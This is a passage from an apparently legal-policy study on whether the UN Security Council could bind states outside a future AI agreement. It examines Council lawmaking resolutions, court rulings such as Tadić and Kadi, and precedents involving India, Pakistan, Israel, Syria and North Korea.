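Marschik observes that under Council legislation a state cannot avoid a new rule in the two usual ways, by refusing to sign a treaty or by persistently objecting while a custom forms. Nepal told the Council in 2004 that it was trying to create something equivalent to a treaty "by its fiat", and Namibia said that states should fill gaps in the law through negotiation.

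The usual answer is that every UN member agreed in advance, under Article 25, to carry out the Council's decisions. Hou cites a more cautious view from Judge Owada, who accepted that Article 25 is in theory a general agreement to be bound but said that in substance it contains no consent to any particular measure. How strong the answer is probably depends on what the UN's founders thought they were agreeing to. A government that joined in 1945 could easily foresee an embargo against an aggressor but was less likely to foresee an instruction to rewrite its banking laws. Even so, Article 25 makes no exception for decisions a member did not foresee.

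Asada defends Resolution 1540 on grounds of urgency. States had developed anti-terrorism treaties piecemeal, each covering one kind of attack, and nothing guaranteed that they would finish the next one in time. Some delegations accepted this argument in 2004 even though they disliked the method. Singapore said that a treaty would be ideal but that there was no time. Switzerland would tolerate the Council making rules "only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need", and the Philippines also called the resolution an exceptional measure.

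Urgency is a good reason to act before a treaty is ready, but a poor reason to make the duties permanent. In Resolutions 1373 and 1540, the Council could have set an expiry date for the duties, or provided for them to end when a treaty on the same subject came into force, but it did neither.

### Fifteen members and everyone else

When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, 176 of the UN's 191 members had no vote on it. Of the fifteen that did, five could each have vetoed it. Marschik sees this as a departure from the principle that states make international law as legal equals. Velásquez-Ruiz (2011) describes the Council's lawmaking as a form of hegemony.

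Resolution 1422 of July 2002, which Wang also counts among the Council's legislative resolutions, shows why critics worry. The United States had refused to join the International Criminal Court and did not want it to try American peacekeepers. At American insistence, the Council asked the court to refrain for twelve months from pursuing personnel from non-member states serving in UN operations. A permanent member had used Chapter VII to protect a state outside a treaty, whereas supporters of an AI mandate would want to use it to bind such states.

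General rules have one advantage for weaker states. *Legislator of Last Resort*, a symposium paper on weapons proliferation, argues that general duties respect the formal equality of states because they apply to every state, whereas sanctions single out one country, though it accepts that the Council has firmer legitimacy as an enforcer than as a legislator. This answers only part of the complaint, because the permanent members are bound by the rules they adopt but can veto any rule they oppose.

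Defenders of the Council's power to legislate have proposed safeguards. Talmon wants states outside the Council to be able to give their views under Article 31 before it legislates. Hinojosa Martínez would make the open debate before Resolution 1540 the model for later resolutions. Asada argues that states need to agree on when and how the Council may legislate. Musmeci adds that the measures should be necessary and proportionate, respect human rights, and leave each government room to choose how to reach the required result.

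Consultation can change a resolution's text, as when India and Pakistan obtained new wording in Resolution 1540, but it only lets states outside the Council express their views, not vote. The practice has also weakened since 2004. Musmeci found that sponsors of later counter-terrorism resolutions negotiated widely but informally, and that most statements at the large public meetings came after the vote.

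### What courts have said about the limits

No court has ruled on whether Resolution 1373 or 1540 exceeded the Council's powers, though courts have considered those powers in other cases. *UNSC and the Rule of Law (2017)* notes that no formal process exists for reviewing Council decisions, which leaves political checks such as criticism in the General Assembly or a refusal to comply.

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with war crimes, was the first person tried by the tribunal the Council had created for the former Yugoslavia. He argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. In October 1995 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber decided that it could examine the question. It held that the Council is subject to the law and that its discretion to find a threat to the peace must remain within the purposes and principles of the Charter. But the judges upheld the tribunal as a measure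 under Article 41, because the measures listed in that article are examples and it excludes only the use of force.

Those who think the Council may issue general rules can cite the *Tadić* decision's broad reading of Article 41. Critics can cite the judges' remark in the same decision that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense. Neither point settles the question, because the tribunal dealt with one war and the judges wrote six years before Resolution 1373.

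In the *Kadi* case, EU courts considered whether they could review measures that carry out a Council decision. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on the UN's list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union had frozen his assets. In 2005 the EU's lower court held that it could test the Council's decision only against the most basic rules of international law, which no state may set aside. The European Court of Justice overturned that judgment in September 2008. It held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a Council resolution, and annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi because he had not had a fair chance to answer the case against him. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the fault.

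The European Court of Justice's judgment limits how a government may carry out a mandate but not what the Council may decide, because the court did not rule that the Council had acted unlawfully.

Resolution 1373 leaves more room for this kind of review because it lets governments draw up their own lists of terrorists. In 2006 the EU's lower court ruled in favour of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, finding that the EU had violated its right to defend itself. Musmeci explains that the court could intervene because the resolution left the choice of names and procedures to governments. That discretion helps a state reconcile its UN duties with its own constitution, but it also gives private parties more to challenge.

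### Ebola, foreign fighters and the meaning of a threat

The Council began to widen its idea of a threat to the peace well before it began to legislate. At a summit in January 1992, its members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could threaten peace and security. In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council determined that the scale of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat. *From State Security to Human Security (2020)* lists the response to Ebola among matters not foreseen in the Council's original mandate.

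However, Resolution 2177 did not invoke Chapter VII, and it mainly urged governments to send help and lift travel restrictions. It is good evidence that a threat to peace need not involve an army or hostile intent, but much weaker evidence that the Council could impose permanent health rules on every state. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, the Council said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement of disputes. COVID-19 was a far larger outbreak than Ebola, so the size of a danger does not predict how the Council will classify it.

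In the foreign-fighter resolutions, the Council imposed new duties to address a familiar threat. Resolution 2178, adopted unanimously six days after Resolution 2177, responded to people travelling to join groups such as the Islamic State. It requires states to make it a crime for their nationals to travel abroad for terrorist acts or training, and for anyone to fund such travel. Musmeci argues that the Council went further here than in its earlier legislation because no treaty or general rule already covered the subject.

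Resolution 2396 of December 2017 is more technically detailed and requires states to collect information about airline passengers before they arrive, develop the ability to analyse booking records, and collect biometric data such as fingerprints and facial images. The resolution had 66 sponsors, but Egypt complained about the "new and costly obligations on all States".

The Council called a new kind of danger a threat in the Ebola resolution without imposing general duties, and in the foreign-fighter resolutions it imposed new duties in response to a danger it had long recognised. A mandate on AI would have to both call a new kind of danger a threat and impose new duties, so neither case is a full precedent.

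### What later acceptance proves

More than a hundred states endorsed Resolution 2178, and hardly any government questioned the Council's right to adopt it or the resolutions that followed. Musmeci bases a legal argument on this change of attitude. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later practice can help to interpret a treaty. The International Court of Justice relied on such practice when it accepted that a permanent member's abstention is not a veto. If UN members consistently support general rules under Article 41, their support is evidence that the article allows such rules.

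Musmeci applies the argument only to terrorism, because the objections to Resolution 1540 show that states had not agreed to Council legislation on other subjects. Supporters of an AI mandate could reply that the resolution passed unanimously and that the Council has renewed the 1540 Committee several times. But Algeria, which voted for the resolution, said in the same debate that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate. It accepted the resolution as an exception, so its vote is better evidence of support for that resolution than for a general power to legislate.

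Ahrnens (2007), in *A Quest for Legitimacy*, helps explain votes like Algeria's. She interviewed people in New York and Washington and analysed the arguments over Resolutions 1373 and 1540 in terms of legality, justifiability, consent and efficiency. She distinguishes a "legal" logic, which appeals to the principles of a legal process, from a "political" logic, which appeals to those of political activity, and treats both as valid but based on different values. In her account, no resolution is inherently legitimate, and states have to keep building and maintaining its legitimacy through argument. On this view, Algeria could reject the Council's legal claim and still accept its political one, though that acceptance may not extend to the next subject on which the Council legislates.

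Governments may also have had self-interested reasons to welcome the foreign-fighter resolutions. The Council has never set a definition of terrorism that binds all states, and Musmeci cites critics who fear that governments use the resolutions to suppress dissent at home. A mandate that restricted governments' own actions would lack this appeal.

Scholars also disagree about whether the Council still legislates. Wang argues that it has largely stopped over the past decade, having learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540. Musmeci counts four legislative resolutions between 2014 and 2019, including Resolution 2396 and a 2019 resolution on terrorist financing that had 69 sponsors. Under Hou's three tests, the binding parts of Resolution 2396 do seem to count as legislation, but Musmeci's list has no example after March 2019. Wang denies that the Council has a general legislative power but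 considers the existing resolutions binding, so a government deciding whether to obey them would reach the same result as under Talmon's view.

### Whether doubts about authority lower compliance

Asada thinks a rule's legitimacy guarantees its long-term effectiveness, which suggests that states will gradually neglect duties they think the Council had no right to impose. There is little evidence for this, and India's conduct doesn't fit it well. In 2002 India's home minister told Parliament that Resolution 1373 made it India's duty to pass the Prevention of Terrorism Act, and *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* describes the resolution as a substantial influence on that debate. In 2004 India protested against the Council's growing legislative powers. A government that disputes the Council's authority at the UN can still rely on it at home to pass a law it wants.

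Similarly, few states had questioned the Council's authority to adopt the passenger-data rules in Resolution 2396, but in 2019 UN monitors found only 65 states generally compliant. Musmeci treats poor implementation as a form of protest against very detailed requirements, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the resolutions' legislative character is not the cause. Some governments lacked the technical capacity, and others were unwilling to share information because they thought the requests were political.

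States' capacity also seems to explain much of the early reporting record on Resolution 1540. The main groups of late reporters were African states and small Pacific islands. India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Iran and Cuba, which had criticised the Council's authority, were in neither group. This comparison is crude, because filing a report is easy and a government with legal objections might avoid a quarrel by claiming to lack resources.

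The clearest case of open refusal concerned ordinary sanctions. In June 1998 the members of the Organization of African Unity declared that they would stop complying with the Council's sanctions on Libya. Two months later the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to a compromise they had long resisted, a trial of the Lockerbie suspects under Scottish law in the Netherlands. The threat of mass defiance was probably one of several reasons for the compromise. These African governments were already tired of the sanctions, and they were acting together. Legal objections would most endanger an AI mandate if many states likewise had a practical reason to refuse and could use doubts about the Council's authority to justify refusing.

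## India, Pakistan, Israel and Syria: Council action on states outside a treaty

India, Pakistan, Israel and Syria were each outside a weapons treaty when the Security Council told them to change their conduct. Their cases are therefore the closest test of whether the Council can bind a holdout to an AI agreement. North Korea and Iran have faced much heavier UN sanctions, but both had joined the NPT, so the Council could accuse them of breaking their commitments. India, Pakistan and Israel had never joined it. Syria had accepted a ban on using chemical weapons in war, but until September 2013 it had joined no treaty against owning them.

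### Resolution 1172 and the South Asian nuclear tests

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May. The foreign ministers of the five permanent members agreed on a joint statement in Geneva on 4 June. Two days later the Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 1172, which Costa Rica, Japan, Slovenia and Sweden had sponsored. The UN press release *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) reproduces the text and the debate.

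The Council asked for a great deal, but it used its firmest verb for the narrowest request.

| Verb in Resolution 1172 | What followed it |
|---|---|
| "Demands" | India and Pakistan hold no more nuclear tests |
| "Calls upon" | Both stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, do not deploy them, and produce no more fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) |
| "Urges" | Both join the NPT and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without conditions, and resume talks with each other |
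| "Encourages" | All states prevent exports that could help either country's nuclear weapons or missile programmes |
| "Decides" | The Council keeps the matter under consideration |

Resolution 1172 does not mention Chapter VII or Article 25. Its preamble recalls a 1992 statement that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens international peace, but the Council did not find that the Indian and Pakistani tests threatened peace. It called them a serious threat to "global efforts" against nuclear weapons. Under the criteria in the Namibia opinion, only the demand to stop testing is arguably binding, and the argument for that is weak.

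The Council imposed no sanctions on India or Pakistan. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, approved of this and said that some governments' unilateral sanctions were unjustified. The Council said it was ready to consider how to ensure that the two countries complied, but it never adopted enforcement measures.

Pakistan's ambassador told the Council that its action lacked realism, legality and morality. He accused the five official nuclear powers of trying to legitimise their own arsenals, and pointed out that India and Pakistan were not the only nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. The United Arab Emirates complained of a double standard in favour of Israel and asked the Council to make the non-proliferation rules binding on all states, but the request led to no action.

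India announced a voluntary halt to testing before the Council voted on Resolution 1172, and Pakistan announced one on 11 June. Neither country has tested a nuclear weapon since. The halt to testing is the one major demand that both have met, but the resolution can't explain India's decision, which came first. India's scientists also said that the May tests had given them the data they needed, so India probably gave up little by stopping.

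India and Pakistan ignored most of the rest. In April 1999 each tested a longer-range missile able to carry a nuclear warhead, and that summer they fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Neither has joined the NPT or the test-ban treaty. Outside analysts now estimate that each has well over 150 warheads.

Individual governments applied what pressure there was. The United States and Japan cut aid and lending, and Australia suspended non-humanitarian aid. The United States began easing its sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

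### The nuclear-trade exemption of 2008

After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, supplier countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear exports. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, with an exception for the five nuclear powers the NPT recognises. India could not meet this condition while it kept its military facilities closed to inspectors.

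On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which had promised India civilian nuclear trade three years earlier. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its halt on testing. The Council had asked India in 1998 to join both treaties, end its weapons programme and stop producing fissile material, but the exemption required none of these.

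The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to it. Any of them could have blocked India's exemption. Instead they restored India's access to nuclear trade that it had lost by staying outside the NPT, which removed one of the main disadvantages of staying out.

The exemption did not directly contradict Resolution 1172, because the resolution's paragraph on exports concerned weapons programmes and the new trade was civilian. Critics argued that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Supporters argued that the deal would open more Indian reactors to inspectors than any appeal to join the NPT had. Both points are fair, but supporters were in effect conceding that the 1998 demand had failed. Pakistan sought a similar deal and has not received one.

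A year later, in Resolution 1887, the Council called on all states outside the NPT to follow the treaty's terms until they joined. The resolution's text, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, lists earlier resolutions on North Korea and Iran by number but covers Resolution 1172 only with a general phrase about other relevant resolutions.

### Israel and paragraph 5 of Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards, while Israel had not joined the treaty and did not accept safeguards on its main reactor, at Dimona. Most of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted on 19 June, concerns the attack, but paragraph 5 "calls upon Israel urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards".

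This was a smaller request than joining the NPT, because a state can accept inspections without becoming a party. Inspections would still have affected Israel's unacknowledged nuclear weapons programme, because inspectors at Dimona would have tracked the plutonium that most outside analysts believe Israel uses in its weapons. But paragraph 5 set no deadline or penalty, and the only follow-up was a request that the Secretary-General keep the Council informed.

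Iraq had wanted military and economic sanctions on Israel, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Security Council Seeking Consensus Statement on Israeli Raid*. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, then negotiated privately for two days. The agency's *U.S. Insists Vote in Council Condemned Raid, Not Israel* reports that they wanted a text that Iraq could accept and the United States would not have to veto.

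*2288th Meeting* (1981), the UN Security Council's verbatim record, shows what each side thought of the result. Kirkpatrick said that her government would approve no decision that harmed Israel's basic interests or was "unfairly punitive". Uganda would have preferred action under Chapter VII but supported the compromise, partly because Iraq did. After the unanimous vote, Hammadi said that the resolution contained no sanctions because of the American veto. The United States had not cast a veto, but the other members knew what it would block and wrote the draft accordingly. A count of vetoes therefore understates how much the veto limits the Council.

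Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, said his country would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves". He also asked how Israel should regard demands that some Council members, including permanent ones, had not met themselves. He had a point, since China and France did not join the NPT until 1992, and the treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards.

Other bodies repeated the request without effect. In 1986 the General Assembly expressed deep concern at Israel's refusal to comply (Jewish Virtual Library, *UN General Assembly Resolutions*). In 1987 the IAEA's member states recalled the Council's request in a resolution that passed 48 to 29, with 12 abstentions (Jewish Virtual Library, *IAEA General Conference Resolution on Israel's Nuclear Capability*). The Council never turned paragraph 5 into a binding demand, and Dimona remains outside safeguards.

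American policy is the most likely explanation. Historians who have studied declassified records describe a 1969 understanding between President Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, under which the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the NPT as long as Israel neither tested nor announced a weapon. If they are right, the United States had accepted Israel's programme twelve years before it voted for paragraph 5, and could support the paragraph because it was only an appeal.

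### How Syria came to join the Chemical Weapons Convention

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs held by opponents of President Bashar al-Assad. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* cites a count of at least 1,144 dead and other research putting the toll as high as 1,466. UN investigators confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who was responsible.

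President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical weapons were a "red line", and the United States now prepared missile strikes. It was not certain that the strikes would go ahead, as the British Parliament voted against taking part and Obama asked Congress for approval that he might not have obtained. On 9 September the American Secretary of State, John Kerry, remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by surrendering its chemical weapons. Russia quickly made a formal proposal to this effect, and Syria accepted.

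The United States and Russia agreed on a plan in Geneva on 14 September. On the same day Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to apply it immediately, although it would not become a party until 14 October. On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, set a timetable for destroying the weapons. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118 a few hours later.

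Syria had therefore agreed to join the treaty before the Council voted, so the Council did not force it on an unwilling state. Syria agreed mainly because of the threat of an attack and pressure from Russia. The resolution made it harder for Syria to back out of the agreed plan.

### What Resolution 2118 added

The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) reproduces the resolution and the statements around it. The Council determined that the use of chemical weapons was a threat to international peace, recalled members' duties under Article 25 and used "decides" for Syria's main obligations. Syria had to give up its chemical weapons, follow the OPCW's timetable and let inspectors into "any and all sites", and it could not reject individual inspectors. It could leave the convention on ninety days' notice, but leaving would not end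 these duties.

The Council did not say that it was acting under Chapter VII, as Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, stressed after the vote. Kerry and the British foreign secretary, William Hague, stressed that the resolution was legally binding. Both can be true, because under the Namibia opinion the Council can impose a duty without invoking Chapter VII.

The compromise was in paragraph 21, in which the Council "decides" to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria fails to comply or anyone in Syria uses chemical weapons. The paragraph named no measures, so governments would have nothing to carry out until the Council adopted another resolution, which Russia could veto. The wording nonetheless sounds automatic, and several ministers welcomed it as a guarantee. Lavrov said that any violation would also have to be "100 per cent proven".

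The OPCW's decision, which the Council attached to its resolution, included a clause stating that it set no precedent, because the situation was extraordinary. A government that objected to similar treatment over AI could quote that clause, but the clause cannot stop the Council from doing the same again.

### Destruction, renewed attacks and the vetoes of 2017

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of them left the country by ship in June 2014, nine months after the vote and during a civil war. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that the declared stock had been destroyed. No other Council demand on the four states achieved a comparable result.

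Syrian forces nevertheless went on using chemical weapons. Chlorine attacks began in 2014. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so Syria did not have to declare ordinary supplies of it, but the convention forbids its use as a weapon. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack.

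These findings directly tested paragraph 21. On 28 February 2017, nine members voted for a draft resolution to impose sanctions on people and companies linked to the chemical attacks, but Russia and China vetoed it.

On 4 April 2017, nearly four years after Syria promised to give up its chemical weapons, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation's mandate. Two days later the investigation reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town. It vetoed two more drafts on 16 and 17 November, the second of which would have extended the mandate by only thirty days, and the investigation ended.

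The United States bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017, and struck again with Britain and France a year later after an attack in the town of Douma. The Council had authorised neither operation.

The convention's other parties could respond because Syria had joined. No state has a veto in the OPCW. In 2018 its members gave it the power to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. The NPT's members cannot penalize India, Pakistan and Israel in the same way because those states never joined the treaty.

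### Syria's undeclared weapons after Assad

Opposition forces overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new government agreed to help find whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 inspectors found chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared. Arab News reports that in August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014.

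The permanent members still disagree about the findings against Assad's government. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador told a Council meeting in September 2026 that he had "reasonable doubts" about them. Cumhuriyet's *Suriye'de, Esad'ın gizli kimyasal silah stokları için imha süreci başladı* reports that Turkey's ambassador welcomed a decision by the OPCW's executive council on restoring Syria's rights at the same meeting. Syria complained that Israeli attacks on its territory had at times halted the work.

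Inspectors are still searching. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general said that they had identified more equipment, probably for producing or using chemical weapons. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition (2026), a Syrian minister said that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. The weapons found in 2026 show that Syria's original declaration was incomplete. A binding resolution with wide rights of access had not exposed them while Assad was in power, and inspectors found them with the help of a later government that wanted them found.

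### Agreement, protectors and threats

The Council achieved more in Syria than elsewhere, perhaps because the permanent members agreed, no state with a veto protected Syria, and the threat against it was credible.

| State | Agreement among permanent members | Protector with a veto | Credible threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | On the demands, but not on sanctions | None openly, though Russia opposed sanctions | None | Testing stopped, but the arsenal grew |
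| Pakistan | On the demands, but not on sanctions | None openly, though China was a close partner | None | Testing stopped, but the arsenal grew |
| Israel | On an appeal only | United States | None | No safeguards at Dimona |
| Syria, 2013 | On a detailed plan | Russia, which helped to write the plan | American missile strikes | Declared stock destroyed, but some weapons kept |
| Syria, 2017 | None on penalties | Russia | American strikes, without Council approval | No sanctions, and the investigation ended |

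The voting rule requires some agreement among the permanent members, but these cases show that even a unanimous vote is a poor predictor of what will follow. The Council adopted all three resolutions unanimously, but the permanent members had agreed on specific steps, deadlines and inspections only for Resolution 2118.

Syria also shows that the Council can sometimes act against a state that has a protector. Russia supported a plan that removed most of Syria's chemical weapons, then blocked punishment when Syria violated it. The United States voted to condemn Israel's attack but would not accept sanctions. In both cases the protector decided how far the Council could go. India and Pakistan had no declared protector in 1998 and still avoided UN sanctions, so the lack of a protector does not guarantee sanctions.

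The case for a credible threat of force rests on Syria in 2013, where the effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of agreement among the permanent members. Russia probably proposed the deal largely to prevent an American attack, and if so, the threat helped produce the agreement. The strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 led to no new agreement in the Council.

There are other explanations for the difference. Assad was fighting a civil war and depended on Russia, and he could give up most of his chemical weapons and keep fighting with conventional ones. India and Pakistan regarded nuclear weapons as essential to their security. They had also just shown that they had them, which made a threat of force against either much less believable. One resolution covered both India and Pakistan, so they are barely separate cases, and with so few examples nobody can tell which factor mattered most.

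South Africa is another reason for caution. It was outside the NPT in 1977, when the Council imposed a binding arms embargo that also barred other states from helping it develop nuclear weapons. It still built six, but dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending and joined the NPT in 1991, without any threat of attack over the weapons. As in Syria after Assad, domestic political change probably mattered more than the Council's demands.

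## North Korea: sanctions on a state that left the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and in January 2003 became the only state ever to announce that it was leaving. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons and to act as though it were still a party to the treaty. This is the closest precedent for a mandate against a state that quits an AI agreement. The order bound North Korea despite its exit, but North Korea still built several dozen warheads.

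### The disputed withdrawal of 2003

Article X of the NPT lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993, after IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its nuclear declaration and asked to visit two waste sites. It suspended the notice that June, a day before the three months ran out, because talks with the United States had begun.

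Du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, report that North Korea claimed on 10 January 2003 that its 1993 notice had only one day left to run, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Most observers thought it had to give a new three months' notice, which would expire on 10 April. The state news agency, KCNA (2003), justified the withdrawal as a response to American nuclear threats. North Korea also told the other parties that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons.

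The April date passed without settling North Korea's status under the treaty. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official records, could not agree on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*. The chairman of a treaty meeting that month took custody of North Korea's nameplate. NTI's *Second NPT PrepCom* describes how he kept it in the room but did not display it with the others. Peace Depot (2024) quotes the UN's disarmament office as still reporting "divergent views" among the parties.

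This vagueness is partly deliberate. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) explains that if governments accepted the withdrawal, they would have to either do nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave, or punish North Korea for using a right the treaty gives it. An AI agreement with a similar exit clause would create the same problem.

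The US State Department also found that North Korea was already violating the treaty when it announced its exit. It had breached Article II, which bans making nuclear weapons, and Article III, which requires safeguards, according to the finding (cited in Hiroshima for Peace). A breach does not obviously cancel the right to leave, but the Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*).

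The Council did very little in 2003. The IAEA's board referred the case in February, but China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement, and North Korea had threatened to treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Du Preez and Potter report that the members met on 9 April, a day before North Korea's notice of withdrawal expired, and only expressed concern. The Council did not impose binding measures until three and a half years later, after North Korea had tested a bomb. The Council later promised, in Resolution 1887, to address any future notice of withdrawal "without delay".

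### What Resolution 1718 ordered

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. It determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security" and acted under Article 41 of Chapter VII. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2006) reproduces the resolution and the debate.

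The Council used two different verbs for North Korea's relationship with the NPT. In paragraphs 3 and 4 it "demands" that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty and to IAEA safeguards. In paragraph 6 it "decides" that North Korea shall:

- abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner";
- act strictly in accordance with the obligations that apply to NPT parties, and with the terms of its IAEA safeguards agreement;
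- give inspectors any further access to people, documents and facilities that the IAEA considers necessary.

Paragraph 6 is the clearest case of the Council imposing treaty duties by decision, because it binds North Korea whether or not its withdrawal from the NPT was valid. North Korea owes the duties under Article 25 of the Charter even if it left the treaty, and under the treaty as well if it did not. Its safeguards agreement would normally lapse on withdrawal, but the Council made the agreement's terms binding again.

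Neither of the other candidates goes as far. Resolution 1540 left states outside the NPT free to keep their arsenals. Resolution 2118 held Syria to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Syria had already agreed to join.

North Korea may be a poor model for a state that never joined an agreement. It had accepted the NPT, taken advantage of membership and probably cheated, so the Council was in a sense holding it to its own promise. India and Pakistan had made no such promise, and the Council did not use comparable language about them in 1998. This difference matters less for paragraphs 5 and 7, in which the Council ordered North Korea to suspend its ballistic missile activities and to abandon its missile programme and any chemical and biological weapons. No global treaty bans ballistic missiles, and North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the Council imposed some disarmament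 duties that North Korea had never accepted by treaty.

North Korea's ambassador said that his country "totally rejected" the resolution and called the Council "gangster-like" for adopting it. That had no legal effect.

### The sanctions from 2006 to 2017

Paragraph 8 of Resolution 1718 required all other states to stop supplying North Korea with heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods, and to stop buying weapons and related technology from it. They also had to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the Council listed, and bar the listed people from entry. The Council only "called upon" states to inspect cargo, and China said at the meeting that it did not approve of such inspections.

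The first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments, lists ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. The Security Council adopted all ten unanimously. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles in the same period.

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, weapons technology and luxury goods; asset freezes and travel bans |
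| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test, May 2009 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports and most arms imports; panel of experts |
| 2087 (January 2013) | Satellite launch, December 2012 | More names on the list |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test, February 2013 | Limits on banking and transfers of cash |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test, January 2016 | Compulsory cargo inspections; first limits on coal and iron exports |
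| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test, September 2016 | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2356 (June 2017) | Missile tests | More names on the list |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two intercontinental missile tests, July 2017 | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test, September 2017 | Ban on textile exports; first caps on oil; limits on new work permits abroad |
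| 2397 (December 2017) | Intercontinental missile test, November 2017 | Tighter oil caps; return of overseas workers; ban on imports of industrial machinery |

Until 2016 the Council mostly targeted the weapons programmes and the people who ran them, but it then began to target the whole economy. For example, it quickly tightened restrictions on coal, North Korea's most valuable export. In March 2016 it banned coal purchases but exempted trade for "livelihood purposes", and buyers used the exemption freely. In November it capped annual purchases at 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million, whichever was lower. Just over eight months later it banned all coal purchases.

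The Council was more careful about oil. In Resolution 2375 it limited refined products such as petrol and diesel to two million barrels a year from 2018. Resolution 2397 cut that to 500,000 barrels, compared with the 4.5 million that American officials thought North Korea had been importing. The Council capped crude oil at four million barrels a year, roughly what China was already sending through a pipeline. China could therefore vote for the resolution without reducing its crude deliveries.

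Resolution 2397 also gave governments 24 months to send North Korean workers home. American officials estimated that nearly 100,000 of these workers were abroad, and the workers' wages earned foreign currency for the state. The Council adopted the resolution 15 to 0, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Security Council Unanimously Adopts New North Korea Sanctions* reported. It has adopted no new sanctions on North Korea since.

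### The committee, the panel and national law

Resolution 1718 created a sanctions committee made up of all fifteen Council members. The committee can add people, organisations and goods to the sanctions lists, grant exemptions, follow up reports of violations and issue guidelines. It must report to the Council at least every 90 days. It decides by consensus, so any member, including an elected one with no veto in the Council, can block a new name. By the end of 2018 the lists included 80 people and 75 organisations.

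The committee has no investigators of its own. From June 2009 to April 2024 it relied on a panel that eventually had eight experts, including one from each permanent member of the Security Council. The panel collected information from governments and other sources, recommended action and published two reports a year. *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a Security Council meeting record, describes this work and notes that the committee still oversees the sanctions without the panel.

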